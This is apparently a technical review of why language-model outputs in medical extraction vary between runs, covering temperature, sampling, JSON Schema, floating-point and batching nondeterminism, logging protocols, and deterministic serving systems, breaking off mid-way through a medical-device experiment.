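# Reproducibility and Parseability of Language Model Outputs in Medicine: Temperature, Structured Formats and Their Limits

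## Temperature, decoding and structured output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In medicine, people use these models to extract facts from clinic notes, match patients to clinical trials, draft documentation and answer medical questions. Many of these jobs pass the model's answer straight to other software, so the answer should be the same when someone repeats the request (reproducibility), and a program should be able to read it without human help (parseability).

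*Demystifying Large Language Models for Medicine* (Jin, Wan and colleagues, 2024), a primer for health professionals, gives the usual advice for making outputs reproducible and parseable. It recommends starting with a temperature of 0 "to get deterministic results for reproducibility" and asking for structured output, such as JSON, so that software can easily parse the answer. Judging this advice requires knowing what the temperature setting does and what a JSON format ensures.

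### How a model picks a token

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. This vocabulary usually contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). A separate procedure, the decoder, then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. A run is one complete response to one request.

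Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so the software first turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, p_i is its probability, and T is the temperature. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) traces the technique to work by Ackley and colleagues in 1985.

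At temperature T, the odds of token a against token b are exp((z_a − z_b)/T), where z_a and z_b are the tokens' logits. The odds depend only on the gap between the two logits and the temperature, and halving the temperature squares the odds.

Suppose a model reads a radiology report and has to label a finding as "present", "absent" or "unknown". For simplicity, assume each label is a single token and all other tokens have negligible probability. The logits are 2.0, 1.5 and 0. At T = 1 their exponentials are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.00, and dividing each by their sum, 12.87, gives the probabilities. Two independent runs agree if they draw the same label, so the chance of agreement is the sum of the squared probabilities.

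| Temperature | present | absent | unknown | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.08 | almost 0 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.99 |

Lowering the temperature from T = 1 to T = 0.2 raises the odds of "present" over "absent" from 1.6:1 to 12:1, but one pair of runs in seven still disagrees. Medical papers sometimes overlook this remaining variation. Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, write that at a low temperature the model will choose only the most likely next token. This is a fair approximation when the leading token is well ahead. If the top two logits were only 0.1 apart, though, the odds at T = 0.2 would be 1.6:1, the same as in the first example at T = 1.

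Real answers are also many tokens long, so small chances of disagreement add up. If two runs had a 0.99 chance of choosing the same token at each of 100 steps, they would match at every step only about 37% of the time. Once they differ at one token, each run continues from a different text, so the later probabilities differ too.

### Greedy decoding, top-p and seeds

As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0 because it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 treats it as a special case and takes the top token every time instead of drawing one at random. Hydari and Iqbal describe this as greedy or near-greedy decoding. In the example, every run returns "present" and agreement is 1.

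Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, which does not always produce the most probable complete answer. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, points out that greedy decoding can miss a likely continuation after a less likely first token. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B, the greedy answer has probability 0.30, while the best answer starting with B has probability 0.36.

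Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest logit, however small its lead. It picks a token with a logit of 2.0 whether the runner-up has 1.9999 or 0, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical variation on the server can change which one it picks.

Methods sections often report two other settings alongside temperature. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, limits which tokens can be drawn. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "present" and "absent" (0.57 + 0.35 = 0.92) and drops "unknown", leaving probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38. A top-p of 0.5 keeps only "present", which makes this choice certain without changing the temperature.

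Computers sample with a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, the seed, into a repeatable sequence of numbers that look random. The decoder lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and selects the token whose interval contains the next number. At T = 1, "present" covers the interval from 0 to 0.57 and "absent" the interval from 0.57 to 0.92, so a draw of 0.60 selects "absent". A second run with the same seed draws 0.60 again and selects "absent" again if the probabilities have not changed. A seed can therefore repeat an answer that the model ranked second. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so the seed has no effect.

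Providers do not guarantee identical outputs even with a fixed seed. OpenAI's guide describes such outputs as "(mostly) deterministic", and OpenAI says elsewhere that responses may occasionally differ even when the seed, the request settings and the identifier of the server configuration all match. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, gives a similar warning. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. A user's post on its forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that one of OpenAI's interfaces marks the setting as deprecated and another does not offer it.

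### JSON, JSON Schema and an example record

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a plain-text format for structured data. The current internet standard, *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), allows strings, numbers, true, false and null, which can be grouped into arrays and objects. An array is an ordered list, and an object is an unordered collection of name-value pairs inside curly brackets.

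Take an invented clinic note:

> Seen for review. COPD in an ex-smoker, one pack a day for 30 years, stopped in 2015. Breathless on stairs.

COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A pack-year is one pack of cigarettes a day for one year, so this patient has 30. A system that extracts smoking history might return this record:

```json
{
  "smoking_status": "former",
  "pack_years": 30,
  "diagnosis": "COPD",
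  "evidence": "COPD in an ex-smoker, one pack a day for 30 years"
}
```

JSON alone puts no limit on which fields appear or what they hold. That is the job of JSON Schema, a language for describing what a JSON document must look like. A schema is itself a JSON document. One for this record could read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "smoking_status": {"enum": ["current", "former", "never", "unknown"]},
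    "pack_years": {"type": ["number", "null"], "minimum": 0},
    "diagnosis": {"type": "string"},
    "evidence": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["smoking_status", "pack_years", "diagnosis", "evidence"]
}
```

Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2020) define most of these keywords in *JSON Schema Validation*. "Type" restricts the kind of value, "enum" lists the permitted values, "minimum" sets an inclusive lower limit, and "required" names the fields that must appear. Allowing null for pack-years lets the system record that the note doesn't mention them. JSON Schema is widely used but is not yet a formal standard. In *JSON Schema*, a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, Dusseault, Wright and Andrews (2026) caution that the draft is not yet ready to replace the versions already in use.

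A validator is a program that checks whether a document conforms to a schema. Dusseault and colleagues require its result to depend only on the schema and the document. This is the most important line in the specification for medical extraction, because it means the validator does not compare the extracted record with the clinic note. A record with a smoking status of "never" and 400 pack-years would pass.

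Jin and colleagues suggest asking for JSON in the prompt, but the model may not produce it. Some services enforce a schema during generation by blocking tokens that would break it.

### Sameness and checkability

Two runs on this note can match in several senses. The strictest is byte-identical output, meaning the same text character for character. For JSON, this is stricter than most purposes require, because a line break or a different field order changes the bytes but not the data. Under the definition of equality in Dusseault and colleagues, 30 and 30.0 are the same number and field order is irrelevant.

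A looser test compares only the label, the short categorical answer, which here is "former". Two runs can produce the same label but quote different evidence. If the second run quotes "stopped in 2015", that phrase supports "former", but a reviewer cannot use it to confirm the 30 pack-years. Equivalent clinical meaning is the loosest test and the hardest to automate. "COPD" and "chronic obstructive pulmonary disease" mean the same thing, although they share hardly any characters. Changing 30 pack-years to 80 alters only one character but describes a very different exposure.

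Any figure for agreement between runs depends on whether researchers count identical text or identical answers. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports both the share of questions on which all runs gave identical text and the share on which all runs gave the same answer once software had extracted it. In one of its tests, a multiple-choice task about humorous edits to film and band names, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95.2% of questions, but did not give identical text in all ten runs on any question.

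Checkability concerns a single output and doesn't require comparing runs. An output is parseable if it is well-formed JSON, and schema-valid if it also obeys the schema. It is correct if it matches the facts about the patient, and supported if its quotation occurs in the source note and backs the values beside it. Small changes to the record can cause an output to meet some of these criteria but not others.

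| Output | Parseable | Schema-valid | Correct | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The record as shown | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Final bracket missing | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pack-years given as the word "thirty" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Pack-years given as 20 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Right values, invented quotation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The record as shown, but the patient has started smoking again | yes | yes | no | yes |

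Software can determine the first two columns from the output and the schema alone. A text search can confirm that a quotation appears in the note, but a reader usually has to judge whether it supports the diagnosis. Checking correctness requires a reference outside the model.

Windisch and colleagues measured format and content separately. They asked GPT-4o for the number of randomized participants in each of 996 trial abstracts, as a bare integer. The share of responses in the right format fell from 98.7% at a temperature of 0 to 89.2% at 2.0, the highest they tried. Among the well-formatted responses, the share within 1% of the true number rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.3%. They suspect that the harder abstracts produced the garbled output and so dropped out of the count, in which case 95.3% overstates the model's accuracy at 2.0. Some of the garbled responses contained the wanted answer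 followed by nonsense, such as "849 Duits.BOTTOM XTrella", from which a person could recover the number but a program expecting an integer could not.

### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

Measurement science has long distinguished two kinds of agreement, repeatability and reproducibility. *Repeatability/Reproducibility*, a teaching page from the French university AgroParisTech, describes repeatability conditions as the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and place, over a short period. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which maintains the field's reference vocabulary, defines *measurement reproducibility* as precision when locations, operators and measuring systems differ.

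For language models, repeatability is agreement between runs with the same prompt, model version, settings and service. Reproducibility is agreement when something changes, such as the wording of the prompt, the model version, the hardware, the company that hosts the model or the day. JCGM advises stating which conditions changed and which did not, as far as is practical. Without that detail, a claim that a medical extraction system is "reproducible" could refer to any of those changes or to none. By these definitions, the temperature of 0 that Jin and colleagues recommend for reproducibility mainly affects repeatability. It removes the deliberate randomness from one fixed set-up but does nothing to keep outputs consistent when the set-up changes.

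Lowering the temperature makes the model's leading answer more frequent, whether or not that answer is true. In the radiology example, if the finding is absent, greedy decoding still returns "present" every time, with perfect repeatability and zero accuracy. Sampling at T = 1 is right about 35% of the time, although its runs agree less than half the time. If the finding is present, greedy decoding is right every time and sampling only 57% of the time.

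## Three views of what makes medical output reproducible

People who build and study medical language models disagree about what reproducible output requires beyond a temperature of zero. Some consider that setting sufficient when a question has only a few permitted answers. Others want to control everything that can affect the output, including the model of graphics processor. A third group doubts that identical reruns are worth pursuing and would rather measure how much answers vary and keep a record of each use.

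### A temperature of zero and a narrow question

Jin and colleagues treat a temperature of zero as the default and would raise it only to get varied answers on purpose, for example for ensembling, in which a program combines several answers. Chat websites usually hide the temperature setting, while programming interfaces and locally run models usually expose it. Jin and colleagues advise against using chat websites during development, partly because these sites give users so little control.

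They recommend JSON for a different problem, which is that software struggles to find the answer in a model's step-by-step reasoning. They advise asking for this reasoning before the answer so that a clinician can check the explanation. Their example, which matches patients to clinical trials, puts the rationale and the short answer in a JSON record, so a program can extract the answer and a person can read the explanation.

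In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) had models answer yes/no questions about the clinic notes of patients with interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. At a temperature of 0, each model's answers agreed almost perfectly over ten runs, and the researchers conclude that a single call per note "would likely be sufficient for clinical deployment". When reproducibility matters most, they suggest choosing a model that lets users set the temperature to 0.

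The researchers put much of their effort into narrowing the questions. They expanded "Has the patient had any respiratory-related hospitalizations?" into a list of rules that count a collapsed lung but not an emergency-room visit. For whether a patient has the disease, the prompt specifies which part of the note takes precedence when two parts conflict. The researchers wrote these rules to improve accuracy, but such rules also settle borderline cases that would otherwise be left to the model.

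Broader questions produced messier answers. When Chen and colleagues asked two models to name the type of lung disease, the models sometimes wrote "HP" and sometimes "hypersensitivity pneumonitis", or returned a ranked list instead of one diagnosis. The researchers needed extra rules to turn each response into a label. Temperature does not explain the difference, because both models had also answered the yes/no questions at 1.0. But the researchers had put less work into refining the broader prompt, which may have contributed.

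A clinic can adopt this approach cheaply and without owning special hardware. With the most expensive model in the study, asking ten questions ten times each cost about $10.50 per note, so asking each question once would cost about $1.05. People reading charts are not perfectly consistent either. The three physicians who set the reference answers disagreed on 10% to 12% of cases before they conferred.

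### Control over the whole system

Suzuki (2026), of the Tokyo company GFLOPS, argues in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* that a system should return exactly the same assessment whenever the documents, the requirements and its configuration are the same. Manufacturers must document that a medical device meets each regulatory requirement. A language model can prepare a preliminary assessment, consisting of a label such as "Satisfied", a short reason and quoted passages, which an expert checks before deciding. Suzuki reasons that the assessment should be reproducible because the expert's recorded judgment is based on what the system displayed.

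"Configuration" here means everything other than the inputs that can change an output. It covers:

- the software that extracts, divides and searches the text
- the prompt template and the permitted labels
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training
- the version and settings of the program that runs the model
- the model of graphics processor and its drivers

With all of these fixed, Suzuki requires byte-identical results at every stage, even if someone interrupts the process, reorders the documents or sends many requests at once. Temperature is only a small part of this. Suzuki tested fourteen commercial deployments at the most deterministic settings they allowed, and every one returned differing assessments for at least one request.

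Suzuki's main argument is that a deterministic system lets a company trace the effects of a change. Suppose a company updates its model and one device's label flips from "Satisfied" to "Not satisfied". If the system's answers vary between identical runs, the company cannot tell whether the update caused the flip without running both versions many times. If the system is deterministic, every difference comes from the update, and the company can list the affected assessments and send them back to the experts. An auditor can also regenerate an old assessment and see the passages the expert saw. When a document changes, the company needs to rerun the model only where the retrieved evidence changed.

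Suzuki considers two alternatives to determinism weaker. Storing every output preserves what the system produced, but cannot show that the system would still produce it. Statistical consistency is enough for questions about populations, but not for an expert's judgment, which is a single decision based on a single assessment. Some researchers value disagreement between runs as a warning that the output is uncertain. Suzuki replies that a deterministic system can give the same warning if its operators vary the configuration.

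Suzuki cautions that byte-level reproducibility does not guarantee accuracy, is not a regulatory requirement and is not enough to validate a system. It also holds only for one class of hardware, so Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, software and drivers along with the records, and accepts that once the hardware is gone, only the stored outputs remain.

Sugihara, Milosavljevic and colleagues (2026), in *A review for navigating the trade-offs*, reach a similar position by comparing open models, which a hospital can download, with proprietary ones. For extracting information from clinical text, they ask users to run the model locally, lock the version of its weights, and log every relevant parameter, including prompts, token usage and timestamps. They reason that providers update proprietary models outside the user's control and do not always offer a seed or fully deterministic decoding.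 They cite experiments by Dietrich and colleagues (2025) in which a commercial service gave different responses even when the server-configuration identifier stayed the same, while small models on local hardware were much more reproducible. The review describes these local models as "near-deterministic" under controlled conditions, which is a lower standard than Suzuki's.

Sugihara and colleagues concede that proprietary models tend to follow a prescribed structure better without extra tuning. For open models, they propose checking the output locally after generation. A validator can check for required fields and correct use of clinical codes, and a hospital can add its own rules, such as requiring a treatment plan for every malignant diagnosis. Such a rule could also reject the record of the never-smoker with 400 pack-years, which passes the smoking-history schema.

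The review also recommends a hybrid in which a local model finds and standardizes the medical terms and a proprietary model writes the final structured record. This improves the formatting, but the model used in the last step no longer has locked weights.

### Measuring variation and logging each use

The preprint *AI Cannot Be Reproduced* argues that byte-identical reruns of language models are unrealistic and also not especially useful. In its account, evaluation and governance still rely heavily on the traditional expectation of repeatability, which language models fit badly because they are probabilistic and depend strongly on the environment in which they run.

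The preprint proposes auditability as the replacement, particularly when people use AI to write or explain something. An auditable system keeps enough of a record for someone to check later how people used it. The preprint recommends layers of logging, with more detail where the risk is higher. On that principle, a researcher who used a model to polish a paragraph might keep a one-line note, while a hospital using one to advise on treatment would keep much more.

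Even if future models become far more reproducible, checking an individual output will still require its provenance: which model and version produced it, from what inputs and settings, and under whose oversight. Repeating the request requires most of the same information. Suzuki also wants the configuration recorded, so the disagreement is over whether anyone with a good record also needs to be able to regenerate the output.

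In the preprint, journals have a leading role in this change. Journals such as *NEJM AI* could specify what authors must log, keep and, where appropriate, share when they use AI, instead of only asking whether they used it. Those standards would then guide hospitals, vendors and insurers, and make it easier to contest a use of AI.

The preprint draws on the MedLog protocol for this kind of logging. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) bases MedLog on syslog, the standard that computer systems use to record events. MedLog creates a record each time a model runs. The table fills in MedLog's nine fields with invented entries for the smoking-history extraction described earlier.

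| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event identifier, times, server, protocol version | Event 4127, 09:14 on 3 March |
| Model instance | Model and version, with links to documentation | The extraction model, version 2.1 |
| User identity | The program or person that called the model | The clinic's nightly extraction job |
| Target identity | The person or thing the output concerns | The patient's record number |
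| Inputs | Prompt, instructions and data | The prompt and the clinic note |
| Internal artifacts (optional) | Reasoning traces, retrieved text, confidence scores | A confidence score for "former" |
| Outputs | What the system gives its users | The JSON record |
| Outcomes | Later actions or results, where feasible | Whether the patient had a lung scan |
| User feedback | Ratings or comments | A nurse's correction to the pack-years |

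The software sends the first five fields when the model starts and adds the others as they become available, so a record exists even if the model fails to answer, and a clinical outcome can be added weeks later. MedLog requires the log to follow a schema, but the model's answer inside it can be free text. To limit data volume, a hospital can keep compact records of every use and save detailed traces only for a random sample, for risky cases or after a major update.

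Noori and colleagues tried MedLog in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. In an intensive care unit in Bern, clinicians had complained that a system for predicting circulatory and respiratory failure raised too many alarms just after admission. The team found in the logs that 16.5% of alarms came in a patient's first hour, and stopped sending those to physicians. They also found that the predicted risk fell as a patient's last laboratory test grew older, even in patients who were about to deteriorate. Nobody at the bedside had noticed this fault.

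An earlier answer can be recovered from a log, but estimating how much a model's answers vary requires repeated runs. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* tested three models on 608 diagnostic cases with five prompts, running each combination 100 times for a total of 912,000 responses. The researchers set the temperature to 0.5 so that there would be meaningful variation to measure, and they say the framework works at any setting.

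Average scores can hide this variation. If a model misclassifies 10 of 100 notes in each of two runs, its accuracy is 90% both times, but for a yes/no label the runs could disagree on up to 20 notes if the errors fall on different patients. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation*, a study of planning conversations about the cost of knee replacement, found similar average performance across three runs, but any two runs agreed on only 95.1% to 96.6% of 408 classifications. The researchers therefore consider stability testing an important step before deployment.

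Medical researchers often don't repeat their queries or address temperature. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a systematic review, covers 36 studies that tested models on radiology questions or recommendations. Only ten repeated their queries, and only two addressed temperature.

### Where the views part

The three positions overlap. Jin and colleagues recommend monitoring models after deployment, and Sugihara and colleagues recommend repeated runs as well as locked weights. The remaining disagreements come down to five questions:

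1. How often do repeated requests return the same answer?
2. When the answers differ, does the difference change anything for a patient or a study's result?
3. What does a required format guarantee beyond output that software can read?
4. Do the answers stay the same when the prompt, the model version or the service changes?
5. Does medicine need identical output, or is a good record of each output enough?

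## Why temperature zero does not fix the output, and how serving can

Greedy decoding removes the random draw by always choosing the token with the highest logit, but the logits for the same request can differ slightly from run to run. These differences begin with how computers round numbers.

### From a rounding error to a different answer

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512, it can hold only even numbers. Adding 1 to 256 should give 257, which lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rounding rule takes it back to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s together first gives a different total:

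(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

A single value inside a model can be the sum of thousands of products, which can be added in many different orders. Graphics processors (GPUs) usually keep the running total in a more precise format and round to bfloat16 at the end, which makes the discrepancies smaller but does not remove them.

The order changes because a server processes many people's requests together, in a batch whose size varies as requests arrive and finish. The software divides up the additions in whatever way is fastest for the current batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the row is alone in the batch, the software splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each unit gets whole rows and adds them from left to right. The same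 row of 256, 0, 1 and 1 therefore sums to 258 when split and 256 when added from left to right.

These small differences pass through the model's layers to the logits. In bfloat16, neighbouring values near 20 are 0.125 apart. Suppose "present" has a logit of 20.125 and "absent" has 20.0. If a different order of addition lowers "present" by one step, the two labels tie, and the software breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary. If that token is "absent", the top token changes, which is called a token flip.

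Measurements are consistent with this explanation. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, compared runs on different GPU models, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared runs with different batch sizes. Both found that when a token changed between runs in bfloat16, the median gap between the top two logits was 0.125.

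After a flip, the model continues from different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by an AI company, describes sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". By the thousandth token there were 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. The first flip was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but the same mechanism could also flip a token that changes the meaning.

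### Why "GPU arithmetic is random" is incomplete

Thinking Machines Lab considers the common hardware explanation for varying outputs partly right but incomplete. According to that explanation, a GPU does thousands of calculations in parallel and adds up the results in whatever order they finish. But the lab's test program multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got exactly the same bits every time. Some GPU operations do add numbers in order of arrival, but a language model does not normally use them when generating text.

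If the server received exactly the same set of requests again, it would produce exactly the same outputs, but a user controls only one of those requests. The other traffic determines the batch size, which determines the order of addition, so the answer varies for reasons the user cannot see. The software lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's output does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Servers that use ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips also work in batches, so they have the same problem as those that use GPUs. When the company's researchers replaced the relevant software routines with batch-invariant ones, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. Hydari and Iqbal point out that setting a seed usually cannot remove this variation in a managed service.

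This also explains how a test can miss the problem. A hospital that tries out a private server by sending one note at a time may see perfect repeatability, then lose it when several departments use the server at once. Even a test under load can miss the problem, depending on the length of the texts. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that for one small model, batching had no effect on texts exactly 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it changed the gap between the top two logits at about 54% of steps in batches of 8 or 16, because the software happened to keep the same order of addition under batching only at 512 tokens.

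Some differences that seem to come from hardware are caused by changes in the prompt, not by numerical effects. The standard prompt template for Meta's Llama 3.2 model inserts the current date. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests that spanned two days, the change of date alone made outputs seem to diverge between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems, until they held the date constant.

### Which tokens flip, and why length matters

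At temperature zero, small numerical differences do not change which token the model picks at most steps. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the top two logits at 2.6 million steps and found a median of 4 to 19, depending on the model. The gap was under 0.1 at about 1% of steps. In bfloat16, switching GPU models typically moved the gap by 0.063, enough to change the top-ranked token at some of those steps.

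The number format greatly affects how often batching changes a token. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran a small Qwen model over the same texts, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. Each row below covers 32,640 steps. No token changed when they repeated the unbatched runs as a control.

| Format | Smallest change seen in the gap | Tokens that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 0.0625 | 320 |
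| float16 (16-bit) | 0.0078 | 45 |
| float32 (32-bit) | 0.000001 | 0 |

Running a model in float32 is a possible remedy, but it takes roughly twice the memory and computation, and it reduces flips without eliminating them. Cooper and colleagues found that close to a tie, the share of steps at risk is proportional to the size of the numerical error, so ten times more precision makes flips only ten times rarer.

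Longer outputs are more likely to change between runs. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, a 100-token JSON record would come out the same 99% of the time, but 5,000 tokens of reasoning written before it would do so only about 61% of the time (0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61). The written reasoning that Jin and colleagues recommend therefore makes the output less repeatable.

The 1 in 10,000 figure is an assumption and may be too low, since the small Qwen model flipped at about 1 in 100 steps in bfloat16. Real flips are also not independent. The formula is still fairly accurate. Cooper and colleagues estimated a flip chance for each model and task from the measured gaps, applied the same calculation, and compared the results with the divergence they observed. The predictions were typically 1.5 times too high. Their most exposed model, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1,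 produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types for every question in two sets of hard questions.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the token probabilities behind the text. They ran four models on four types of GPU, repeating each question 50 times alongside varying other questions. Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied most, while those close to 0 or 1 barely changed. The logits shifted by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the pattern comes from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%, raising one token's logit by 0.1 raises its probability to 52.5%. If that token's logit is already 5 higher than the other's, the same change raises its probability from 99.3% to 99.4%.

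Under greedy decoding, a token with a mid-range probability may change between runs, but a small shift need not change it. A token whose probability falls from 0.80 to 0.78 is still selected. At temperatures above zero, the same shift can change the answer even with a fixed seed. In the earlier radiology example, if rounding moved the boundary between "present" and "absent" from 0.57 to 0.58, a draw of 0.575 would select "present" instead of "absent". Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run could show how vulnerable an answer is to these shifts, because its token probabilities indicate which choices were close. For a short label, a hospital could check this with little effort wherever the service returns token probabilities.

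The evidence on batch size is mixed. Fu and colleagues saw larger variations in larger batches for all four models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who tested one much smaller model, found that the typical disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. Sending requests in small batches is therefore not a dependable fix.

### Keeping the order of addition fixed

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order at every batch size. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer such kernels as an option.

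Using the same order for every batch slows generation, because no single order is fastest for all of them. Thinking Machines Lab's early version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs that ordinary vLLM generated in 26. On much larger models, Zhao and colleagues found that batch-invariant kernels cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. The slowdown can also affect users who didn't ask for repeatability. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed deterministic output forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%.

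The option also does not cover every way a server can vary its work. A server may read a long prompt in chunks, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared all the logits bit for bit under several such variations. vLLM's batch-invariant mode produced matching logits every time with Llama 3.1 8B, but in none of the 90 comparisons with Google's Gemma 3 4B that changed how the server divided the prompt. SGLang's deterministic mode also had mismatches on Gemma. Most bit-level mismatches would not change which token is chosen, but they show that a setting that works for one model may not work for another.

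Vosti, the serving engine that Qin and colleagues built, fixes the choice of kernels in advance and reuses stored calculations only when the preceding text matches exactly. A computer-checked proof shows that, for a fixed model and set-up, batching, chunking and reuse cannot change a request's logits. Vosti also passed all 5,488 test comparisons across seven models. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but processes prompts more slowly, which is a drawback for tasks with a long clinical note and a short answer. It runs on only one GPU, which rules out the largest models. The proof establishes only that the output is repeatable, not that it is meaningful.

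Zhao and colleagues keep the fast kernels and control the batches. Their system, CoRun, processes each prompt separately, then generates answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with dummy entries. Because the batch size never changes, ordinary kernels add numbers in the same order each time. CoRun produced 15% to 324% more text per second than batch-invariant kernels.

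CoRun suits a clinic that processes thousands of notes overnight better than a doctor waiting for one answer, because processing dummy entries takes time. With only one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the batch had more than 64 places. The direct test of its repeatability used only 32 prompts per model, with at most eight tokens of output each. For longer answers, the guarantee depends on a mathematical argument from the design.

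Another approach is to generate quickly and check afterwards. The LLM-42 system periodically recomputes recent tokens in a fixed way and rolls back if they differ. It can do this only for the requests that need it, so the overhead depends on how many there are. *MarginGate* (2026) checks only the steps where the top two logits are close. If the check changes the token, the system also repairs the stored calculations for that step. According to Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, MarginGate restored identical output on Llama 3.1 8B by checking 18.56% of steps. It is difficult to decide what counts as close. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's own tests, a single flip at an unusually wide gap of 0.875 raised the threshold needed to catch every flip.

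None of these systems guarantees the same output on a different model of GPU. With ordinary bfloat16 software, Cooper and colleagues found that 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and task, produced different text on at least one pair of three NVIDIA GPU models. One remedy, LayerCast, from *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), stores most of the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32. That reduced the share to 0.51% or less. Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, also keeps the order of addition in the model's largest calculations the same on all three GPUs. Only one problem still produced different text, and its final answer was the same on all three. The difference came from a part of the model where ReproFuse does not yet fix the order. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

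### Training the model to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty changed the model instead of the server. During fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular kind of task, they added a penalty whenever the model's top two logits were too close. They set the required gap at twice the 99.9th percentile of the disturbance that batching caused. A wider gap requires no extra computation when the model is in use.

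Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the number of flips from 197 to 128, and the share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The training made close calls rarer but could not eliminate them, and the remaining flips happened at the same typical gap as before because the disturbance from the hardware had not changed.

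On this evidence, the trade-off is not worthwhile for medicine. The penalty widens the gap between the model's two most likely tokens even when the top one is wrong, so it can make a wrong label more stable. The benefit did not carry over from mathematics to programming tasks, and the researchers trained only models with fewer than 500 million parameters, far smaller than most models in medical studies. Ordinary fine-tuning may be a better option. In a separate test, fine-tuning on relevant text without the penalty reduced flips by 22% and improved the model's predictions.

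### A controlled test with medical device documents

Suzuki tested batch invariance on the preliminary assessments of medical device documents described earlier, a task close to medical use. Suzuki is the paper's only author and works for GFLOPS, which sells the system tested, AskDona Assessment. Suzuki is also the inventor on a provisional patent application for the system. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results.

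The experiment used Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on one GPU. Suzuki prepared 70 prompts from public documents about blood glucose meters, some of them about 130,000 tokens long. With batch invariance on and requests sent one at a time, each prompt's outputs were byte-identical across all 700 runs over two days. Suzuki then sent the prompts from eight senders at once, five times each, with batch invariance on and then off.

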